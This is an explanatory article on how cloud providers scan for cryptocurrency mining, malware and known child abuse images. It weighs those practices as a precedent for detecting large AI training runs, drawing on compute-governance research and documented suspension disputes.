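# Cloud providers' abuse scanning as a precedent for detecting large AI training runs

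## What can a cloud provider see of its customers' computing, and why does that matter for AI training?

Cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud rent out computing, storage and networks in their data centres. They already search their services for some kinds of abuse, such as cryptocurrency mining, malware and known child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Some researchers want providers to notice when a customer trains a very large AI model, and they cite providers' existing duties as a precedent. The strength of that precedent depends first on how much of a customer's activity a provider can see.

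### Renting a machine

The customer, a person or an organisation, rents the computers and decides what runs on them. Anything the customer runs, such as a website, a mining program or the training of a model, is called a workload. Workloads run on physical servers. A server meant for AI holds ordinary processors (CPUs), several AI chips (usually graphics processing units, or GPUs, from NVIDIA), memory, storage and network connections. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), AI data centres differ from other data centres in their large number of AI chips and the speed at which those chips can exchange data.

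Many customers need only part of a server, so the provider splits one physical computer into several virtual machines, each of which has its own operating system and behaves like a separate computer. Software called the hypervisor does the splitting, divides the processor and memory among the virtual machines, and keeps customers' data separate. It can also read the memory of every virtual machine it manages, unless the provider's design or the hardware prevents this. Google Cloud uses this access to look for cryptocurrency-mining software while customers' machines are running.

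A customer can also rent a whole physical server without the provider's hypervisor, an arrangement called bare metal. Amazon offers this because some programs need direct access to the processor and memory, according to All Things Distributed's *Reinventing virtualization with the AWS Nitro System* (2020). VMware, for example, can run its own hypervisor on Amazon's hardware. The provider can no longer see most of what happens inside the server, but it still runs the network and knows who rented which server and for how long.

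Companies that train the largest models are at the far end of this scale. They rent clusters of thousands or tens of thousands of linked AI chips, often for months, and generally don't share them with other customers. Some, such as Meta, do not rent at all but run their own data centres, which makes them their own provider.

### Training, inference and the counting of operations

Training is the stage at which a model learns from a large body of data. The computer processes some of the data, measures the model's error and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine what the model produces. It repeats these steps for weeks. Inference is the use of the finished model, for instance to answer a chatbot user's question, and the weights stay fixed. The same chips can do both, so an order for ten thousand GPUs does not show which one the customer plans to do. Developers also test designs before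 training and refine the model afterwards. Refining models has become a large business of its own. In describing its Rubin hardware, NVIDIA lists "post-training" alongside initial training as a separate way to improve models with more computing.

The usual unit for the size of a training run is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single piece of arithmetic, typically an addition or a multiplication of two numbers. An estimate of the total takes four quantities:

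total operations = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × seconds of use × share of the peak achieved

A provider can get the number of chips and the time used from the customer's bill, and the chip's peak rate from its data sheet, but it has to measure or guess what share of that peak the chips achieved. Heim and colleagues estimate that a customer would need around 60,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips for 90 days, running at 34 per cent of their peak, to reach 10²⁶ operations. That comes to about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations per chip per second. Such a total is only an upper limit on the size of any one training run, because the customer may have divided the computing among many small runs or used it to serve users.

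A frontier training run is one at or near the largest scale yet attempted. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ total operations, and a US executive order of October 2023, which the next administration revoked, set one of 10²⁶. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) reported that three or four models were above the lower threshold, and that the computing used to train notable models had doubled roughly every six months. At that pace it grows tenfold in about twenty months, so a fixed threshold soon covers runs that are no longer near the frontier.

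They argue for watching computing because it is physical. Nobody can easily buy or run tens of thousands of advanced chips without attracting notice, whereas data and algorithms are much harder to restrict. They concede that a frontier threshold would miss a dangerous model trained with as little computing as AlphaFold 2, which predicts the structure of proteins better than people can and took fewer than 10²³ operations to train.

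### The layers of visibility

Usage data are the records a provider makes while running the service, such as chips rented, hours, power drawn, network volume and account details. Customer content is what the customer stores or processes, including files, code, training data, model weights and the contents of memory. The table is a slightly regrouped version of the inventory that Heim and colleagues compiled from interviews and providers' published policies.

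| Layer | Examples | Kind | Do providers have it already? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account and billing records | Name, payment details, chips rented, hours of use | Usage data | Yes, for billing |
| Power and network volume | Electricity drawn; traffic between servers and to the internet | Usage data | Yes, for maintenance |
| Chip telemetry | How busy each chip's cores and memory links are | Usage data | Some do; difficult on bare metal |
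| Operation counters | Operations executed, sorted by numerical precision | Usage data, near the border | Unusual for a single customer |
| Memory contents | Running code, weights, data in process | Customer content | Depends on the provider's design and on encryption |
| Disk contents | Stored files, training data, saved weights | Customer content | Depends largely on who controls the encryption key |

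Providers keep the records in the upper rows for commercial reasons. They must know how many chips a customer had and for how long in order to bill them, and they must monitor a cluster's power and network to keep it healthy. A regulator could trust some of these records more than others, because a customer can give a false name but can hardly fake how many hours it occupied a chip.

It is less clear how much detail providers ordinarily see. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield describe operators' information as "minimal" and mention only the chips, the times of use and the internet traffic. The longer paper, published the same month and also led by Heim, adds power draw, traffic between servers and the activity of individual chips. It relies partly on six interviews with large and small providers, who indicated that they often collect such data to improve their services. Practice presumably varies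 between firms, but six interviews are too few to establish how much.

The line between usage data and customer content is also not sharp. Counters inside a chip can record how many operations it performs, which is about the most direct measure of how much computing a workload has used. The count contains no customer files or model weights, but Heim and colleagues think a provider would have to describe this kind of collection clearly in its terms of service. They also warn that some metadata could reveal details of the customer's data.

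Whether a provider can read a customer's memory depends largely on how it built its system. Google's hypervisor can read it. AWS says its equivalent, the Nitro System, gives no person or system any mechanism for reading a virtual machine's memory or the data on its encrypted disks. AWSInsider (2024) reported that the company makes the same claim for data that customers send to GPUs and to Amazon's own AI chips. AWS also hired a security consultancy, NCC Group, to review the architecture, and reports that it found no gaps "as a matter of design". That is decent evidence about the design, but weaker evidence about every machine in service. The design also means that AWS engineers cannot examine certain subtle faults in place and have to reproduce them on separate hardware with the customer's help. Two of the largest providers therefore differ completely in what they can learn from a customer's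 memory, but both know how many chips the customer has rented.

### What encryption hides

Encryption at rest scrambles the data on a disk. This protects the data if someone steals the disk, but it keeps the provider out only if the provider cannot use the key. A provider that encrypts the disk with its own key can still read the contents. Customers can instead manage or supply the key. According to Google Cloud's documentation, its malware scanner, which examines copies of customers' disks, does not work on disks encrypted with either kind of customer key. Encryption in transit similarly hides the contents of network traffic, but not its volume. Neither method protects data in use. A processor ordinarily works on unencrypted data in memory, and a model stays in memory throughout training.

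Confidential computing addresses that remaining gap. The processor sets up a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that the hypervisor cannot read. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains how a GPU joins it. The GPU and its driver first agree on a secret key. Then, in a step called attestation, the GPU uses a key fused into the chip to provide evidence that it is genuine and runs approved firmware. The customer's program starts only after this check succeeds, and from then on the hardware and driver encrypt data passing between the processor and the GPU. The hypervisor cannot access the keys, and the system destroys them when the virtual machine shuts down.

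This is a stronger barrier than AWS's promise about its own staff, because the customer can check the hardware for itself. It also hides some usage data from the provider, along with the content. In its full confidential mode, the GPU switches off its performance counters, because an observer could use them to infer what the chip was doing, and limits remote management to basic information about the card's health. The provider could then no longer use those counters to estimate the size of a workload. It would still have its billing records, and presumably its electricity meters and network traffic figures, since those sit outside the chip. It could also still cut the power or the network connection. Nertney and Mandakolathur say the technology does not guard against that or against sophisticated physical attacks.

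Until recently, confidential computing could protect only a small group of GPUs compared with a training cluster. On NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell generations, one confidential virtual machine can use at most eight GPUs, and on Hopper the traffic among those eight is unencrypted. The Vera Rubin generation, whose chips NVIDIA describes as in full production, extends the protection across a rack of 72 GPUs. A frontier training run still needs many racks and the provider's network to connect them, but the trend is towards providers seeing less.

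### The proposal for cloud providers

Heim and colleagues published *Governing Through the Cloud* in March 2024, when the US executive order was still in force. The paper argued that governments were writing rules for AI developers without a good way to check compliance, and that cloud providers could act as intermediaries between the two. It gave providers four roles, including securer and record keeper. As securers, providers would protect models, algorithms and training data from theft. As record keepers, they would retain selected usage data, most of which they already collect, so that a government could study trends or investigate accidents.

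Acting as a verifier demands more of a provider, which would have to confirm who a large customer is, determine whether a workload is training or inference, and compare the computing used with what the customer had declared. As enforcers, providers would restrict or refuse service, for instance by withholding the chips for a run above a threshold until the developer showed that it had notified the government. The paper treats reporting separately. It suggests that in many cases a provider should keep its records to itself unless it finds a violation or receives a lawful demand, though regulators might want providers to report very large training runs without being asked.

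Heim and colleagues think providers can probably use usage data to establish a workload's type and how much computing it consumed, although the experiments supporting this have so far been well short of frontier scale. They reject direct access to customers' code and data as "not acceptable". To answer finer questions, such as which dataset a model learned from, providers would need tools that use confidential computing to let a customer prove one fact about a workload without disclosing the rest. Such tools were unproven in production when they wrote. Confidential computing hides workloads from the provider, but these tools might eventually use it to give the provider better evidence than it has now.

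### The precedent in dispute

The paper presents these roles as an extension of private companies' existing legal duties. Airlines verify passengers' identities, banks act against illicit payments, and cloud providers, according to the paper, are legally required to detect and report CSAM. The last claim is imprecise for the United States, where the law requires providers to report CSAM they know about but not to search for it.

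The argument for treating abuse scanning as a precedent is that looking for large training runs would be a small step from what cloud providers already do. They inspect customers' computing for abuse, and some scan memory and files. Detecting a very large training run might require only the records they keep for billing and maintenance, and it would affect a small number of companies without exposing anyone's private photographs. If the more intrusive search is acceptable, it seems odd to object to the less intrusive one.

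Sceptics reply that the existing scans rely on conditions that training does not meet. Scanners for malware or CSAM typically compare what they find with known examples, and no example exists of a model that has not been trained yet. Possessing CSAM is a crime, and hidden cryptocurrency mining software usually harms the customer whose machine it runs on, so that customer has good reason to want it found. Training a large model is lawful, and the customer may have good commercial reasons to keep it secret. The provider is also sometimes the developer, or the developer's close partner, and would then be policing its own business. Whether these differences rule out scanning for training or only make it harder depends on what makes each existing scan work, which differs between mining software and CSAM images.

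## How do cloud providers detect cryptocurrency mining and malware?

Cryptocurrency miners use computers to race to solve a numerical puzzle, and the winner receives newly created currency. Hardware and electricity are expensive, so thieves prefer to mine on somebody else's account. With a stolen password or access key, an intruder can start virtual machines in a cloud customer's name, install mining software on them and leave the customer with the bill. Microsoft describes attackers who set up large amounts of computing capacity this way and choose the processor types that mine fastest. Peacock's *Protecting customers against cryptomining threats with VM Threat Detection* cites Google research in which 86 per cent of compromised cloud machines were used for mining.

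Malware is software written to do harm, including cryptocurrency miners that intruders install. Cloud providers look for both mining and malware, often with the same tools. Mining is easier to detect because of how it works.

### Why mining is easy to recognise

Bitcoin and many other currencies rely on a scheme called proof of work. The miner takes a batch of recent transactions, attaches a number of its own choosing and runs the whole through a hash function, which turns any input into a fixed-length number that looks random. If the output falls below a target that the currency's rules set, the miner wins. Otherwise it changes its chosen number and tries again. For a function with a 256-bit output, the average amount of work is:

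expected attempts = 2²⁵⁶ ÷ target

Nobody knows a useful shortcut, so mining software repeats one short calculation for as long as it has a processor to run on.

The rules also fix which hash function everyone must use, since other participants have to check the winner's answer. A miner who altered the function to avoid detection would produce answers that nobody accepts. Hash functions contain fixed numbers, called constants, which a program computing the function normally holds in memory. SHA-256, the function Bitcoin uses, starts from eight values derived from the square roots of the first eight prime numbers. Harmless software often computes SHA-256 too, for instance to check downloads, so those values alone would be weak evidence of mining. Constants from a function used almost only for mining are stronger evidence. Microsoft's *How Azure Security Center detects a Bitcoin mining attack*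 describes an automated alert that led the company's researchers to a ring of miners using Cryptonight, a well-known mining algorithm.

Mining also leaves traces on the network. A lone miner might wait years for a reward, so most join a pool, which divides the work and shares the rewards. A pool has to tell its members what address to connect to, so security companies can list these addresses and cloud providers can check for connections to them. Mining also keeps an account's processors busy day and night, often on machines that were all created at once.

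Attackers can hide some of these signs by rewriting the program, sending its traffic through a private relay to conceal the pool's address, or running the miner at half speed, which halves their earnings. But they cannot change the hash function that the currency requires. A company that trains a model has far more freedom, because it writes its own code and needs no outside pool. Training and mining both produce a heavy, steady load, but that is the weakest of these clues because so much legitimate computing produces it too.

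### Reading a running machine's memory

Google's Virtual Machine Threat Detection is an unusually well-documented case of a provider looking inside its customers' machines. It is part of Security Command Center, Google's security suite for cloud customers. The detector runs in the hypervisor, the software layer underneath the customer's machine, whereas security software ordinarily runs as an agent, a small program inside the machine it protects. Somebody has to install and maintain an agent, it slows the machine a little, and an intruder who takes over the machine can attack it. Peacock describes detection from the hypervisor as "nearly universal and hard-to-tamper-with". Sunil Potti, then head of Google's cloud security business, told VentureBeat that Google first developed the technology to protect its own properties.

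The scan begins immediately after a customer creates a virtual machine, and the service repeats it every 30 minutes. From the hypervisor, it reads the machine's memory without pausing the machine or using any of its processor time. According to Google Cloud's documentation, the service then analyses several kinds of information:

- the names of the applications that are running, and how much processor time each process uses;
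- hashes of memory pages, the small fixed-size blocks into which an operating system divides memory;
- readings from the processor's hardware performance counters;
- information about the machine code that the processor has executed.

One of two tests compares hashes of memory from running programs with hashes of known mining software. Identical blocks of memory give the same hash, but changing a single byte gives a completely different one. A match is strong evidence that a known miner is present, but an attacker can evade this test by modifying the program enough to change its hashes.

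The other test uses YARA, a pattern-matching tool common in malware research. A YARA rule lists sequences of text or bytes and a condition, such as how many of them must appear. Google's rules look for memory patterns typical of miners, including proof-of-work constants. A modified miner still needs its constants, so this test can catch programs that the first one misses. It is presumably more prone to false alarms, because a program might contain the same constants for another purpose. Google labels a case that both tests catch as a combined detection.

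If either test succeeds, the service tries to identify the process responsible and sends the customer a finding, at most one per process per day. Google rates these findings as high severity and recommends that the customer deal with them immediately. Scanning at intervals works well against mining because mining pays only when it continues. A miner that ran only between two scans might escape detection, but half an hour of mining on a rented machine earns almost nothing.

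Google lists three categories of mining finding, all based on the hash and YARA tests. It does not document how much the other inputs, such as processor use and the performance counters, contribute to a decision.

### Recognising mining from hardware counters

Performance counters in a processor count events such as completed instructions, failed attempts to find data in fast nearby memory, and wrongly predicted branches in a program. Programmers use these counts to find out why software runs slowly. In principle, the counts can also help spot miners, because a program that repeats one calculation millions of times a second produces a steady and rather unusual mixture of events, while a web server's mixture changes with its visitors. A provider can use this method without a copy of the program or access to its data, and rewriting the miner's code would not help an attacker much if the new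 version still had to do the same arithmetic.

Gangwal and colleagues worked on detecting mining from hardware counters in 2019. Microsoft (2021) presented a defence against cryptojacking (unauthorised mining) that combined its Defender for Endpoint product with a threat-detection technology from Intel. Google's use of counters as an input is better evidence that the method is useful in practice, because it is part of a service in daily operation, but Google publishes no accuracy figures for it.

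A provider could detect mining without reading customers' memory if performance counters alone were enough to recognise it. The provider would still need a distinctive pattern to look for, and mining has one because its arithmetic is fixed in advance.

### Scanning disks and the operating system for malware

Malware in general lacks the fixed features that mining software shares, so detecting it depends more on examples researchers have already collected. Google's service makes temporary copies of a virtual machine's disks at least once a day and scans the executable files on them for signatures of known malware, while the original disks stay in use. A finding includes information about the file and the signature it matched, and Google rates it as medium severity, one step below a mining finding.

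Disk scanning also works outside Google's data centres. Customers on the most expensive tier, Enterprise, can have Google examine the disks of their virtual machines on Amazon's cloud. Memory scanning cannot be extended this way because it depends on Google's own hypervisor. A company could therefore let an outsider inspect its stored files relatively easily, but inspecting a running machine through its hypervisor requires the cooperation of whoever operates that hypervisor.

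Rootkits require a different approach. A rootkit is malware that hides in the operating system's kernel, the core program that controls the rest of the machine, and it can make the system misreport what is running. A monitoring agent inside the machine may therefore see only what the rootkit allows. Google's service identifies the customer's operating system, finds the kernel in memory and compares its hashes with those expected for an unmodified copy. It also checks for contradictions. For example, a process waiting for the processor should appear in the kernel's list of processes, so one missing from that list is probably being hidden.

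The rootkit check shows that a detector does not need a sample of the attacker's program if it has a reliable record of what a healthy system looks like. Such a record exists for the kernel because the operating system's maker publishes one version that thousands of customers run unchanged. A customer's own AI software has no standard version to compare it with.

### What Google's scan cannot reach

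Google Cloud publishes a fairly long list of exclusions from its scan. Besides disks encrypted with customers' own keys, the most important are Confidential VMs, its virtual machines that use confidential computing. Peacock says that Google never processes their memory for this purpose. A customer can therefore avoid the scan by choosing ordinary Google products, without needing special skill or having to explain why.

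Other gaps are mostly technical. The mining scan focuses on Linux programs and has limited coverage of Windows, while the rootkit check works only on Linux. The disk scan reads three partition formats, but not NTFS, the usual one on Windows. Some customers' internal security policies prevent Google from cloning their disks. The service also does not support virtual machines on Arm-based processors, which include the Grace and Vera chips that NVIDIA pairs with its GPUs in its largest AI systems. This excludes some of the hardware that matters most for training.

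It is also unclear whether the scan can inspect AI chips at all. A GPU has its own memory, separate from the server's main memory, and a model's weights are stored there for most of a training run. Google documents only inputs from the CPU side (processor use, processor counters, memory pages and executed code) and never mentions GPU or accelerator memory. The scan might still recognise mining or training software that uses a GPU, because part of that software runs on the CPU and sends work to the GPU. But this service does not prove that Google can inspect a model while it trains.

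### Detection from network records

Amazon's main tool is GuardDuty, a monitoring service that customers use to watch their own accounts. Google scans the memory of virtual machines from the hypervisor, but AWS's Nitro System, as AWS describes it, leaves no way to do this. GuardDuty works mainly from records of what goes in and out of the machines.

AWS's GuardDuty uses flow logs and DNS logs to detect mining, according to *GuardDuty EC2 finding types*. Flow logs record which internet addresses a machine exchanged traffic with, but not the content of that traffic. DNS logs record the names a machine looked up in DNS, the directory that translates names, such as a website's, into numerical addresses. GuardDuty raises a finding when a machine contacts an address or looks up a name that AWS associates with cryptocurrency activity. Another finding covers names with poor reputations, based on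 a model that scores names by characteristics that suggest malicious use.

GuardDuty uses the same records to detect other malware. Infected machines are often controlled by a command-and-control server, so GuardDuty compares a customer's traffic with lists of such servers. It also tracks each machine's usual behavior and reports departures from it, such as an unusual volume of traffic to one remote computer. Because DNS over HTTPS encrypts domain name lookups and can help conceal malicious activity, GuardDuty also reports a machine that starts using it with an unfamiliar server.

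An address match is weaker evidence of mining than a miner's code in memory. GuardDuty's finding covers cryptocurrency activity in general, and AWS acknowledges that a customer may be managing coins or running other blockchain software. Findings based on flow logs also do not cover traffic that uses IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses, and an unlisted private relay would hide the mining pool behind it. But address matching needs no access to memory or files, and a program cannot evade it by changing its own code.

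GuardDuty also examines the commands that people and programs send to the customer's AWS account, such as a request to start new machines. Customers can turn on an optional feature called Runtime Monitoring, which AWS says collects data from the workload itself. AWS's *GuardDuty Runtime Monitoring finding types* warns that an attacker may control some fields in the runtime logs, including file paths. Any tool that collects evidence inside a compromised machine has this problem, and avoiding it was one of Google's reasons for scanning from beneath the virtual machine.

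Microsoft offers comparable alerts in Defender for Cloud, its security product for Azure customers. According to Microsoft's documentation, one alert detects cryptocurrency mining by analysing the domain names that a machine looks up. *Alerts for Azure VM extensions*, part of Microsoft's documentation for Azure in China, describes a preview feature more closely related to AI hardware. It reports failed attempts to install GPU software on virtual machines that have no GPU, because attackers who want to mine sometimes install that software everywhere they can. The provider can observe these attempts without reading anything from a chip.

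A provider can monitor both memory and network activity. Google Cloud's *Cryptomining detection best practices* recommends using a log-based service, Event Threat Detection, alongside the memory scan, and treats certain findings from either as signs that a miner is running. Like Amazon's, Google's log-based findings include connections to IP addresses and domain names associated with mining.

### A service for the customer

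All the products described so far are designed for a customer who is the victim and would want to know about the miner. They alert the customer, who decides what to do and can turn the product off.

If a company mines cryptocurrency on purpose, AWS recommends that it create a suppression rule in GuardDuty, which silences the mining finding for the machine concerned. Google's memory scan was opt-in at launch. Google now enables it automatically for organisations on the Premium tier, but they can still disable it entirely or for particular projects, which are Google's containers for related machines, files and settings.

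Leaving the scan on is usually in the customer's interest, because Google Cloud makes customers pay for charges that result from poorly secured resources. Google Cloud's *Security Command Center Cryptomining Protection Program* lets a Premium or Enterprise customer claim up to $1 million in credits in any 12-month period if Google fails to detect an attack and notify the customer. The customer must file the claim within 30 days of the start of the attack.

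Google evidently has some confidence in its scanner, since it compensates customers for miners it misses, but the compensation programme has narrow terms. It excludes Windows machines, confidential machines, Google's container and serverless services, and any mining that the customer started. Customers also lose their entitlement once Google has sent almost any relevant warning. An alert about a leaked password counts, even if Google never detects the miner that the thief later installs. The programme is therefore weak evidence of how many miners the memory scan itself catches.

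Claimants must also help improve the scanner. Google can ask them for the mining program, the attacker's disk images and the attack logs, though they may remove sensitive material first. Each missed miner can provide a signature for detecting later ones, so this kind of system improves steadily against crimes that happen often.

Because the customer controls the security product, a developer that wanted to conceal a training run could decline it, disable it or suppress its alerts. Such a product is therefore of little use as a model for regulation, however closely it can monitor the customer's workloads.

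### The provider's own policing

Providers also look for mining to protect themselves, since they are likely to bear the loss when a fraudster opens an account with a stolen card or uses up free trial credit. Google forbids mining during free trials and requires prior written approval for any other mining, according to Google Cloud's *Policy violations FAQ*. Blockchain work that uses few resources doesn't need approval, so the restriction seems to be more about the load on Google's machines than about cryptocurrency itself.

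Google apparently does not use the memory scan when it polices its platform on its own behalf. Mitchell (2026), in *Google Cloud outlines targeted response to cyber threats*, reported that the company does not inspect processes inside customers' virtual machines and infers mining from infrastructure telemetry, such as unusual patterns of processor and memory use and the rapid creation of machines. This makes sense if it describes only Google's own policing, because Virtual Machine Threat Detection, which Google also offers, does inspect processes. Mitchell's account is second-hand and gives few details, so the exact boundary between the two systems remains uncertain.

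If the account is right, the policing is a better precedent than the memory scan. The memory scan is more impressive technology, but it serves willing customers. The policing applies whether or not the customer wants it, and it appears to rely on usage data, the same general kind of information that proposals for detecting training runs would use. It is also less precise, because a provider that sees only heavy use has to guess at the purpose and can guess wrong.

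Google uses algorithms to flag projects that appear malicious or in breach of its terms, then emails the project's owner the reason and how to fix the problem. Since January 2025 it has also sent the customer a log entry in a standard format, which other software can act on automatically, for instance by shutting down the machine. Dininger and Sundararajan (2025) explained in *Introducing Google Cloud Abuse Event Logging to enable automated incident remediation* that email alone had caused problems with consistency and automation. Google provides the notices on a best-effort basis and does not promise to catch everything.

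According to Google Cloud's documentation, these entries can include the virtual machine's name, when the detected mining started and ended, and the action taken (a warning, suspension or reinstatement). The fields don't indicate which measurement raised the suspicion.

Google has milder options than suspension. Potti told VentureBeat that Google could reduce a suspect machine's capacity during an investigation, and Mitchell reported that Google throttles malicious traffic and treats suspending a project as a last resort. But a customer who ignores a warning risks suspension, and in an emergency Google may suspend a project without warning. According to Google Cloud's *Project suspension guidelines*, Google shuts down a suspended project's workloads, users lose access to it, and after nine months Google marks it for deletion, which takes about 30 more days.

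Google may suspend a customer's billing account over suspected fraud or a missed payment, which stops everything the account pays for. To recover the account, the customer may have to submit documents, enter a verification code or make a payment. These checks concern who is paying and require no information about what the machines were doing.

Customers appeal through a form in Google's online console. Google Cloud asks them to explain what caused the problem, whether the behaviour was intentional, whether an intruder had got in and what they have done about it. A staff member reviews the appeal and usually replies within two business days. Customers whose intentional and legitimate work triggered an alarm can provide a business justification. Google says such mistakes are extremely rare, but it publishes no figures on them.

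### When the provider gets it wrong

Complaints on Google's public forums give some idea of how mistaken suspensions happen, though they are one-sided and some users may have had a miner on their machines without knowing it. Harrison (2019), in *Project repeatedly suspended*, described a hobby project that ran a long series of computations. Google suspended it as a suspected mining operation, restored it two days after an appeal and suspended it again a week later. This happened four times. Harrison found no sign of an intruder and concluded that something in his usage must resemble mining. If he was right, the appeals reversed each suspension but did not stop the detector from flagging the project again.

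Hadi (2018), in *Google Cloud project suspended, because of cryptocurrency mining*, offered a different explanation. He suspected that Google suspended his company's project because of a relay the company ran on Google's machines. The relay passed users' traffic to a mining pool, while the users mined on their own hardware. If the relay was the cause, Google had detected a real connection to mining but wrongly concluded that the mining took place on its machines. The suspension also cut the company off from its database.

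In these disputes the customer often has less information than the provider. Adarsh (2020) posted an email suspending his project for alleged mining, and a reply in the thread said the project had been falsely flagged. A more recent complaint, *Project suspended for alleged crypto mining*, came from the operator of a web app for live entertainment. The suspension had locked the operator out of the logs needed to look for an intruder, so the operator asked Google which machine or time period had triggered the alarm. Abuse logs can now contain those details, but they are of little use to customers who cannot open them.

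The most damaging case so far was Google's suspension of Railway's account on 19 May 2026. Railway hosts other people's software, with more than three million users and about ten million services, and runs part of its own system on Google Cloud. Railway's *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026) called the suspension incorrect. It explained that programs running elsewhere also became unreachable, because Railway's records of network routes depended on the suspended machines and stored copies of those records expired. Google lifted the suspension after about nine minutes, but full recovery took around eight hours, according to TechRadar's *Google Cloud accused of suspending major customer without any warning* (2026).

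Cryptocurrency mining seems to have been part of the background to Google's suspension of Railway's account. TechRadar reported that Google had seen a surge in abuse, particularly mining, across many accounts and had warned the affected users beforehand. Railway disputes that there was a warning. Its report, as quoted in Birchtree's *Google suspended Railway's account, taking down their entire platform for hours* (2026), describes an automated action against many accounts with no prior contact with individual customers. InfoQ (2026) noted that Google had issued no public statement explaining the suspension. Perhaps one of Railway's users was mining, since Google expects companies that host other people's software to enforce its rules on those people, but none of these reports establishes that.

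Whatever the cause, the episode casts doubt on how consistently Google treats suspension as a last resort. Railway has millions of users and reportedly spends at least $10 million a year with Google, but an automated process still cut it off. One Railway customer made an emergency move to Microsoft's cloud. Wrongly suspending a training run would probably also cost its owner a lot, since thousands of expensive chips would sit idle until someone at the provider reviewed the case.

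Outsiders cannot tell how often such errors occur. Google's guidance on abuse does not give the level of processor use that raises suspicion, the number of projects Google suspends for mining or the share of appeals that succeed. AWS's guide to GuardDuty findings and Microsoft's lists of Defender alerts cover warnings to customers and do not explain how either company itself polices mining. Providers have an understandable reason to keep thresholds secret, because miners could stay just below a published one. That reason does not apply to totals and error rates, which outsiders would need to judge how well usage data alone distinguishes mining from other heavy computing.

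## How does matching files against lists of known child abuse images work?

Most providers look for copies of child sexual abuse images that a person has already examined, because software cannot reliably tell an abusive photograph from an innocent family one. Cryptocurrency mining is detectable because every miner of a currency has to do the same arithmetic, but abuse images share no such feature. Matching catches a good deal because offenders repeatedly circulate many of the same pictures, as Microsoft found. It also requires the provider to process customers' files, which policing mining apparently does not.

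### Exact and perceptual hashes

An exact, or cryptographic, hash matches only identical files; common examples are MD5 and SHA-1. Google uses this kind of hash to recognise known mining software in memory. Copies of a photograph, however, rarely stay identical for long. Resizing a picture or saving it in another format changes its hash, even if a viewer would see no difference, and offenders used to evade detection by adding a small mark to the image.

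A perceptual hash gives similar values for pictures that look alike. The best-known is PhotoDNA, which Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed in 2009. Microsoft has never published the full algorithm, but Steinebach (2024), in *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, pieced together its likely steps:

1. The program converts the picture to greyscale and shrinks it to 26 by 26 pixels.
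2. It divides the result into 36 overlapping squares.
3. For each square it calculates four numbers, from 0 to 255, that measure how sharply the brightness rises or falls across and down the square.
4. The resulting 144 numbers are the hash.

Resizing a picture has little effect on matching because the method shrinks every picture to the same small size. Recompression mostly removes fine detail that the shrinking would have removed anyway. Cropping interferes more with matching because it shifts the picture relative to the grid of squares. Rotation and mirroring also defeat the basic method, though Microsoft announced an update in 2023 that handles both.

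### From a verified image to a closed account

First, a person looks at an image and decides that it shows abuse. In the United States, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) keeps lists of hashes for such images. NCMEC uses MD5, SHA-1 and PhotoDNA, according to *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024). The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) does similar work in Britain. According to a guide for AWS customers, IWF analysts assess every item individually, and member companies receive the hashes so they can look for the images without storing them.

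When a user uploads a picture, the provider computes its hash and compares it with the hashes on the list. If it is close enough to one of them, the provider flags the picture, and an employee may then look at it. The provider can remove a confirmed image and suspend the account, and US law requires it to report the material to NCMEC.

Human review varies a lot between services. At Amazon Photos, reviewers verify each match, and Amazon says the service reported 21,437 images from 3,069 accounts in 2025. Amazon Bedrock, through which AWS customers use AI models, has no human review. In the EU, 216 Google users appealed against suspensions in 2024 and 19 got their accounts back, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025), which compiles companies' own descriptions of how they scan mail and messages.

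A mistake in the list is worse than a mistake in matching, because adjusting the software can't fix it. If an analyst lists an innocent picture, every copy of it will match perfectly. Google, Microsoft and LinkedIn told the Commission that their own analysts review listed items or check the quality of existing hashes. Outsiders can hardly check the lists themselves, because possessing the images is a crime. When Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel submitted *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* (2026), they had asked organisations with access to the material for help with an independent test and had received no positive response.

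The list also determines what the system looks for. Steinebach points out that PhotoDNA works on any kind of picture, so anyone who replaced the list could use the same infrastructure to search for something else.

### Setting the threshold

The usual way to compare two PhotoDNA hashes is the Euclidean distance:

distance = √(sum of the squared differences between corresponding numbers)

The provider chooses a threshold and flags any upload whose distance from a listed image is below it. As an invented example, suppose a hash had four numbers instead of 144, and the list held one image with the hash (10, 40, 200, 90).

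| Upload | Hash | Distance | Flagged at threshold 10? | Flagged at threshold 30? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recompressed copy | (12, 41, 198, 90) | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Cropped copy | (22, 24, 185, 90) | 25 | No | Yes |
| Unrelated holiday photo | (18, 56, 192, 94) | 20 | No | Yes |

For the recompressed copy, the differences are 2, 1, 2 and 0. Their squares add up to 9, so the distance is the square root of 9, which is 3. A threshold of 10 misses the cropped copy, while a threshold of 30 catches it but also flags the holiday photo. No threshold classifies all three images correctly, because the holiday photo is closer to the listed image than the cropped copy is.

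PhotoDNA has no official threshold, as far as Steinebach knows. He tried several on 2,000 photographs of cheerleaders in similar poses. At a threshold of 150, the hash matched about 99 per cent of recompressed or resized copies to their originals and never matched two different photographs. But when he cut nine rows and nine columns of pixels from pictures 400 pixels long, it matched only 16 per cent of them, compared with about 87 per cent in a set of larger pictures. Steinebach considers 150 to 175 a good compromise, though he expects that a service checking billions of images might need a lower threshold.

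### The claim of one error in 50 billion

Supporters of PhotoDNA often say that it wrongly matches no more than one image in 50 billion. That figure began as a requirement that Microsoft, NCMEC and Farid set for the technology in 2008. Farid later gave it as an estimate in testimony to the US Congress, and the European Commission has repeated it. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel could find no explanation of how Farid arrived at the estimate.

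*Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022) offers some support, citing large-scale tests that suggest about the same rate when nobody is trying to fool the system, but those tests are private. ICMEC, an international child-protection organisation, has given a figure of one in 10 billion, and Steinebach cites an NCMEC claim of less than one in a trillion, which he suspects is unrealistic. These claims are about one product but differ a hundredfold, so they probably don't all rest on measurements of the same thing.

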